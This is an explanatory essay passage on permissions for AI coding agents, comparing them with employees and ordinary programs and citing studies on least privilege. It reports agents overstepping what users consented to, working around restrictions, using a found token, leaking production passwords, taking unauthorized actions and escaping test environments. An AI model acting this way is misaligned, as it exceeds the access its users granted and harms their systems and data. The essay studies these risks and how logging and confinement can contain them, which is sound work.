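People sometimes obey fraudulent emails, but agents can also be influenced by text that seems unrelated to the choice they are making. When Parkinson and colleagues added a note about each tool's typical response time, which didn't mention power or safety, DeepSeek-v3.2's early use of stronger tools rose from 18.6 to 30.7 percent. This responsiveness to text can also help the user. In a small set of scenarios from *Overeager Coding Agents*, one model in Claude Code overstepped 17.1 percent of the time when the request didn't state what the user consented to, and never when it did. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points across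 a more varied set of scenarios, so a clear statement helps, but probably less than the small test suggested.

When something blocks them, both people and agents may seek more privileges, as many Windows XP users did. But agents are skilled at finding another route and unusually persistent. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first as root and then under tighter limits that the agents weren't told about. The share of runs in which an agent stopped early barely changed. In two tasks that the researchers examined closely, the extra cost under the strictest limits came almost entirely from building workarounds, such as compiling missing tools from source code.

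These workarounds stayed within the limits, so they show resourcefulness rather than disobedience. But an agent may treat a missing permission as just another technical problem. PocketOS's agent solved its problem by finding a token, and while an employee might do that too, they would be more likely to wonder whose token it was.

Employees know many unwritten rules about acceptable behavior. Most would understand that permission to consult a forum doesn't include posting their employer's code there. Agents have read a great deal about such norms but don't apply them reliably. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* found that agents were barely less likely to take an action when there were signs it could have wide effects. An unsure employee can also draw on months of experience with the same colleagues, while an agent often starts a session with little more than the request and whatever files it can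 find.

An employee who misuses a permission may lose a job or face legal action. An agent has no job or money to lose, and Zhang and colleagues point out that its user may be held responsible instead. Some earlier permission systems gave employees a budget for risky access, which they had reason to save because spending it quickly made an audit more likely. In their proposal for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues note that an agent doesn't fear an audit, so something outside the agent has to enforce its budget. Training can penalize bad choices in advance, but this only partly replaces a deterrent.

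Copies of the same model are also likely to share its faults. A hundred copies of one agent could all misread the same instruction, whereas 100 employees have different habits and doubts, and one of them may object to a bad idea. Even different agents can make the same mistake. On one database task in *SNARE*, all four combinations of agent and model leaked the production passwords. A model's output can vary from run to run, so copies don't always behave identically, but a second copy may not catch the first one's errors.

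### Where agents are easier to manage

Some of the differences favor agents. A host program can record every tool call an agent makes, while much of what an employee does leaves no record. However, *Overeager Coding Agents* had to record both shell commands and calls to the agents' built-in file tools, because a log of the shell alone would have missed some changes.

A company can also test an agent far more thoroughly than a job applicant. Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent 100 times on the same task with full access and 100 times with restrictions. When a company finds a fault, it can correct every copy with one change to the host program or its settings, which is faster than retraining employees, some of whom will forget what they learned.

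Restrictions that fit the task can have little effect on agents' success. Of the 89 tasks in *Permission Denied*, 50 had a standard solution that still worked under the strictest limits. Agents succeeded in 73.8 percent of attempts at these tasks with full access and 71.8 percent with restrictions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Agents don't get impatient with an account that has few permissions. An employee who has to request access several times a day may complain, borrow a colleague's password or persuade the administrator to grant everything at once. An agent can request a permission for six minutes, give it back and request it again. Whoever approves the requests may still get annoyed, so the advantage depends on software being able to handle most of them.

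### How agents differ from ordinary programs

An ordinary program does only what its developer decided in advance. If an enrollment program gets a temporary error, it retries, stops or does whatever else its code specifies. It can't find an administrator's tool and use that instead. An agent may handle the same request differently the next time.

Ordinary programs aren't necessarily safe. Tymshare's compiler destroyed the billing file even though its developers had set all its steps in advance, and a virus can do harm by running exactly as written. Unlike the compiler, an agent can also notice that a request looks odd and ask about it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8 percent of runs.

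For permissions, an agent resembles both an employee and an ordinary program. Like an employee, it interprets requests and chooses how to carry them out. But it runs as a process, so the operating system can confine it far more tightly than an employer could reasonably confine a person. For example, the system can let it open only one folder and revoke its access when it finishes a task.

### The case for broad access

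Broad access makes agents more useful. An agent that can search a user's mail, check the calendar and edit a spreadsheet can do jobs that none of those permissions would allow alone. Surapani and colleagues say that least privilege is harder to achieve for agents because agents are valuable for their ability to act flexibly. They want researchers to measure how often a permission system refuses legitimate actions and how much work it makes for users, as well as how many attacks it prevents.

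*Permission Denied* found that all 12 agents completed fewer tasks under its strictest policy, with success rates falling by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. The cost per task rose by 16 to 167 percent. Seven tasks became impossible. On the other 82, most of the loss came from removing root access, which lowered the success rate from 72.5 to 66.9 percent. Adding strict file and network limits and tighter privilege restrictions lowered it only slightly more, to 65.1 percent.

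But this experiment mainly measures the effect of granting too few permissions. The researchers applied the same policy to every task and deliberately didn't add websites that particular tasks needed, which least privilege would have allowed. The drop in success was also concentrated in the 32 solvable tasks whose standard solution broke the policy, where success fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent. An administrator can identify such tasks beforehand by running the standard solution under the limits, then either grant the missing permissions or find another method. This is practical for recurring jobs but not for new requests.

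People who favor broad access can reply that nobody can foresee what an agent will need. Yan and colleagues' results support them, and a task may not have a single right set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found that about 30 percent of tasks using Microsoft's online services, and about 3 percent of those using Google's, had more than one smallest set of permissions, each allowing different operations.

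When people are unsure what access an agent will need, they have a reason to let it request more later, but not necessarily to grant everything at the start. Much of the access people grant in advance goes unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services in which accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions. Agents may also use access they don't need. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on tool choice, an ordinary tool would have worked in every scenario, but many agents used a stronger one after a temporary error.

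The most ambitious argument for broad access is that better judgment could eventually replace limits. We give experienced administrators root access because we trust their judgment, and no rule could list every situation in which they should use that access. Models' judgment also varies enough to suggest that it can improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used stronger tools too early far less often than most of the other models, and training aimed at this problem made it less frequent in every model that Yang and colleagues trained.

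The experiments give less reason to expect judgment to improve automatically as models become more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 both completed about 95 percent of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of unauthorized actions in any configuration and GLM 5.3 the highest. More reasoning didn't reduce the overall rate, and general safety training didn't reliably improve tool choice. Future training may do better, but the best result from Tu and Tu's training, an error rate of 0.79 percent, would still mean about eight errors in every thousand cases.

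An attacker or a misleading request can also undermine an agent's good judgment. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that explicit constraints, not what someone has persuaded the model to do, should determine an agent's authority. Constraints help only if they hold, and in 2026 agents at leading laboratories got out of their test environments.

Agents with limited permissions still need good judgment. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out that a permission check can allow an action even when the information behind it is out of date. If an agent has permission to pay an invoice, the check may not reveal that someone disputed the invoice an hour ago. Better judgment would prevent some mistakes that limits have to allow. It would also make agents more useful within their limits, since an agent that retries an ordinary tool after a temporary error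 can finish the job without a stronger one.
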